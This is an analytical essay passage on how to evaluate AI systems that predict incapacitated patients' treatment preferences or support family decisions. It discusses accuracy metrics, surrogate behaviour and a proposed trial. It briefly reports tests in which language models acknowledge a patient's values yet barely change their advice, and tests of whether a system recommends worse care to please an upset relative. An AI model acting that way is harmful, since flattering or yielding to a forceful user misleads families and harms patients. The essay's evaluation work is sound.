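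Overall accuracy can also hide this kind of failure. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave language models people's earlier survey answers and had them answer 17 new tasks as those people would. The models were 67.8 to 72.0 per cent accurate. The researchers also checked, for each question, whether the models gave higher answers for the people who had given higher answers themselves. Most of these correlations were below 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For about half the tasks, the correlation was no better than a random baseline. A model that gives everyone a typical answer can score well on accuracy without distinguishing S from her neighbour. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person do not solve this problem.

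The 86.7 per cent agreement in the Singapore workshops should be treated with caution for a different reason. It includes participants who changed their minds after reading the program's recommendation.

### What 85 per cent means

Earp and colleagues cite a figure of about 85 per cent from a project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues that used interview transcripts. The researchers calculated it by dividing the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers when asked the same questions two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the model matched 68 per cent of participants' answers.

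Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency is fair, because a model can't be expected to predict answers that people give almost at random. But accuracy can exceed consistency. Suppose each of S's answers to a yes-or-no question matches her settled view with probability *p*, and her slips are random. Two of her answers will then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 80 per cent of the time, *p* is about 0.89, so a model that always predicted her settled view would match 89 per cent of her answers and have a relative score of 111 per cent.

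If her answers agreed only 60 per cent of the time, the lowest reliability Kim gives for stated treatment preferences, the same perfect model would match 72 per cent. A raw score of 70 per cent could therefore be excellent or mediocre. Along with raw accuracy, developers should report how often the same people give the same answers when asked the same medical questions again.

### A small test of assisted surrogates

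In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported a test of P4-DT, a personalised predictor, with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. P4-DT predicted 81.7 per cent of the patients' choices correctly. Surrogates predicted 55.0 per cent correctly on their own and 61.7 per cent with P4-DT's help. These percentages correspond to 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, which would be five decisions per pair.

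If all 60 decisions were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for accuracy would be about 42 to 67 per cent for the surrogates and 70 to 89 per cent for the system. The real uncertainty is greater, because the decisions came from only 12 patients and one unusual family could affect several decisions. P4-DT probably did better than these surrogates, but they did worse than the surrogates in the 2006 review, so its lead might be smaller over more typical relatives.

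Help from the system added only four correct predictions, which one or two surrogates could have accounted for. If the surrogates had copied the system's predictions, they would have gained 16.

Some surrogates may not have been trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who thinks dialysis would only prolong her mother's suffering has little reason to change her answer when software predicts that her mother would want it.

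People also tend to assume that their relatives think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners'. They mostly predicted that their partners would decide as they would. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. A surrogate may therefore think a prediction is wrong because it contradicts their own preference.

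Surrogates might also accept the prediction but distrust the explanation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment that could separate these reactions, in which chatbot replies to eight everyday dilemmas varied the recommended decision and the reason for it independently. In a similar experiment, S's husband could be shown a prediction that she would refuse feeding, with the explanation sometimes being that she valued independence and sometimes that she feared being a burden. If he accepted the prediction only with the first explanation, more accurate predictions would do little to persuade him.

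Starke and Jox feared that relatives would be unable to resist an accurate predictor. In this small test, relatives mostly did resist, although no real patient was at stake and no hospital was waiting for an answer. An individualist would regard most of this resistance as a missed chance to correct mistakes, while someone who thinks the family should decide might see relatives properly using their own judgment.

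### Whether advice changes with the patient's values

A system could also have accurate information about a patient's preferences and still give advice that doesn't reflect them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which have newer successors. Each model advised on a cancer case and a heart case, first with no stated preferences and then with 12 different statements from the patient. In one, the patient said that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5.

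The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4 (13 to 27 per cent). When a statement should have made treatment more or less aggressive, the rating moved in the right direction between 62.5 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before giving advice made its ratings slightly less responsive.

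Advice that repeats the patient's wishes and then recommends much the same treatment could easily mislead a family. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because a small shift might have been right and because two models started at 2, so a patient who wanted gentler treatment could lower the models' ratings by at most one point, or 25 per cent of the maximum. Basu used only two cases, ran each combination once, and relied on the models' own ratings of their advice. A larger study would need doctors to judge how much each statement should have changed the treatment.

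### What accuracy takes for granted

Apart from Basu's, these tests score a prediction against one person's answers. They can show that a system predicts her choices well, but not that her choice should settle the matter, because the scoring is based on that assumption.

Suppose the mother with heart failure privately answers that she would want treatment at home, and her daughter says hospice. The test marks the daughter's answer wrong. That is right if she was trying to say what her mother would want. But if she was saying what the family ought to do, her answer could be correct on Fan's view even though it differs from her mother's. In that case, improving her score would mean teaching her to predict her mother's answer instead of judging what the family should do.

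Scoring the software against families' actual decisions would not satisfy Fan either, since families sometimes decide badly.

The relational position makes it hard to decide when to record a person's preference. Ruth might choose the operation when she answers alone and the tablets after talking to her husband. If researchers score a system against her first answer, they ignore anything she learned from the conversation. If they use her second, the system could score well by predicting what her husband wants. They would need to know why she changed her mind before choosing which answer to use.

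Even an individualist should not count every mismatch as an error. In Sehgal's study of dialysis patients, 31 per cent would have given their doctor and surrogate complete leeway to override their stated choice. A surrogate who overrides such a patient's choice because he thinks it best for her has done what she allowed. Researchers could ask each patient how much leeway she would give and count only the departures she would object to. This would be a better test of respect for the individual, whether her answer reflects her deeper values or only what she would choose on the day.

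Balch and colleagues suggest instead predicting how patients would rate their lives after treatment. Developers can check such predictions against the questionnaire answers of patients who recover. Most of the 68 studies in their review concerned orthopaedic and spinal surgery. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, the typical model could tell them apart 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the studies tested whether the predictions changed practice, and only six examined fairness between groups of patients. Such predictions suit the best-interests standard, but nobody in S's condition can fill in the questionnaire needed to check them.

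### Measuring deliberation and family decisions

If the system is supposed to help people think together, researchers could check whether everyone understood the prognosis, whether each person spoke, and whether relatives could explain a view they disagreed with. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) offers a way to measure the range of people's thinking. It asked 62 people facing a major life decision to write down every thought they had about it, and then to continue with a conversational agent. Comparing the two stages shows what the agent added.

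A longer list of considerations is not necessarily a better one, because software that suggests ten reasons will lengthen the list even if none of them matters to the patient. Researchers who read the transcripts may also prefer articulate families and give low marks to a couple who settled the question in three sentences because they had been talking about it for years.

Another measure is whether the decision followed the patient's process preferences. Researchers could ask the patient beforehand who should decide, whom to leave out, and how much leeway to allow, and later check whether her family complied. This is simple to score and catches a failure that treatment accuracy misses. However, her preference may have changed since she stated it, or she may not have chosen it freely. If a patient names her husband as the decision-maker because she is afraid of him, the system would get a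 perfect score for handing him the decision.

Surrogates' distress matters too. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed comparing how relatives fare when they make the decision themselves and when clinicians rely on a predictor. Researchers could use standard questionnaires for anxiety and post-traumatic stress some months after the decision. Lower distress would be welcome, but it could come from a good decision, from blaming the software for a bad one, or from the end of an exhausting period of care. For example, S's father might feel better if the doctors kept feeding her, regardless of what she would have wanted.

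For a family-based system, the natural measure is whether relatives reach an agreement. It is also the easiest to satisfy by pressure, since a frightening father can produce unanimity in minutes. Researchers should therefore ask each person privately what they think, before and after the family decides. Imagine testing two systems with 100 families each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Families that agree in public | 90 | 75 |
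| Of these, families with a private dissenter | 30 | 10 |
| Families that agree in public and in private | 60 | 65 |

System A looks better until researchers see the private answers. But some people who report disagreeing may have willingly given way because the matter was more important to someone else, so researchers should also ask whether they felt able to object. Others may be too frightened to admit their disagreement even in private, and researchers would count them as agreeing.

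Testers can separately check whether the software itself gives way to a forceful relative. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) presents the same medical cases with either the patient or the patient's adult child asking for advice. Some ask neutrally, while others ask for the worse option, stress what they can manage, appeal to their beliefs about responsible care, or express fear and guilt. Software that recommends worse care because a son is upset, when the facts are the same, fails on any of the three positions. A different recommendation may be justified, though, if the son adds a relevant fact, such as that he cannot lift his mother.

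### A trial comparing the three systems

No published trial compares systems built on the three positions. One could recruit people who have a serious illness but can still decide, along with the relatives who would probably be involved if they lost capacity. Researchers would assign families at random to ordinary care or to one of the systems:

| Group | Planning with the patient | Relatives decide without her |
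|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | A nurse discusses future care with the family | The nurse answers their questions |
| Individual system | The patient answers the software's questions alone | It predicts her choice and shows the evidence |
| Deliberative system | The patient and relatives discuss her values with its help, and each can also speak to it alone | It shows what they said, apart from anything private, and asks for their reasons |
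| Family system | The family agrees how it will decide and what each member could take on | It sets out the medical facts and the burden on each person, and helps them seek a joint decision |

Every group would get the same amount of time, because an extra hour with a nurse might help more than any software. The patient would first record her answers to eight hypothetical cases, including one like S's and one like Joan's. She would also say how sure she was, how much leeway she would give, and who should decide. A month later, her relatives would work through the same eight cases without her. A researcher would then talk to each of them and the patient privately.

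The trial would have to be much larger than the test of P4-DT. Suppose surrogates in ordinary care match 68 per cent of patients' answers and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 78 per cent. They would need about 305 independent decisions in each group. But a relative who misjudges one case is likely to misjudge others. If each family made eight decisions and the correlation between them were 0.2, the researchers would need 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4, times as many. That is about 730 decisions, or just over 90 families, in each of the four groups.

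Tests should mainly measure outcomes that supporters of all three positions already accept. They all have reason to want the family to understand the patient's prognosis and the likely results of treatment. They should also all count it against a system if a relative uses it to threaten someone, or if it reveals a confidence or misreports what someone said. Even Fan's account includes fallback rights, which apply when a family stops caring about the patient's interests.

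All three supporters could also accept accuracy as a test of the software's evidence, and would disagree only about what the family should do with its estimate. Someone who thinks S's family should decide can still use an accurate estimate of what she wanted. Researchers could check calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80 per cent confidence turn out right about 80 per cent of the time. They should check it separately for patients with unusual views, because a system can be well calibrated overall and consistently wrong about a minority.

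The remaining outcomes would be the ones they dispute: how often the relatives' decision matched the patient's answer, how well the family deliberated, and whether it reached an agreement that nobody privately rejected. The researchers should report these separately, because a combined score would require weights, and a high enough weight on any one outcome could decide which system won.

If the family system left more people misinformed or afraid to speak, even a familist would have reason to reject that version. If the systems did equally well on the shared outcomes and each did best by its own standard, the trial would not settle which one a hospital should use.

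The researchers would also need to check results from hypothetical cases against real care. They could follow the families for several years and compare the treatment of patients who lost capacity with the wishes those patients had last expressed. Current care may leave plenty of room for improvement, since *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. Those who recover could say whether their relatives had decided well, but the study would lack the views of patients who died after their relatives refused treatment.
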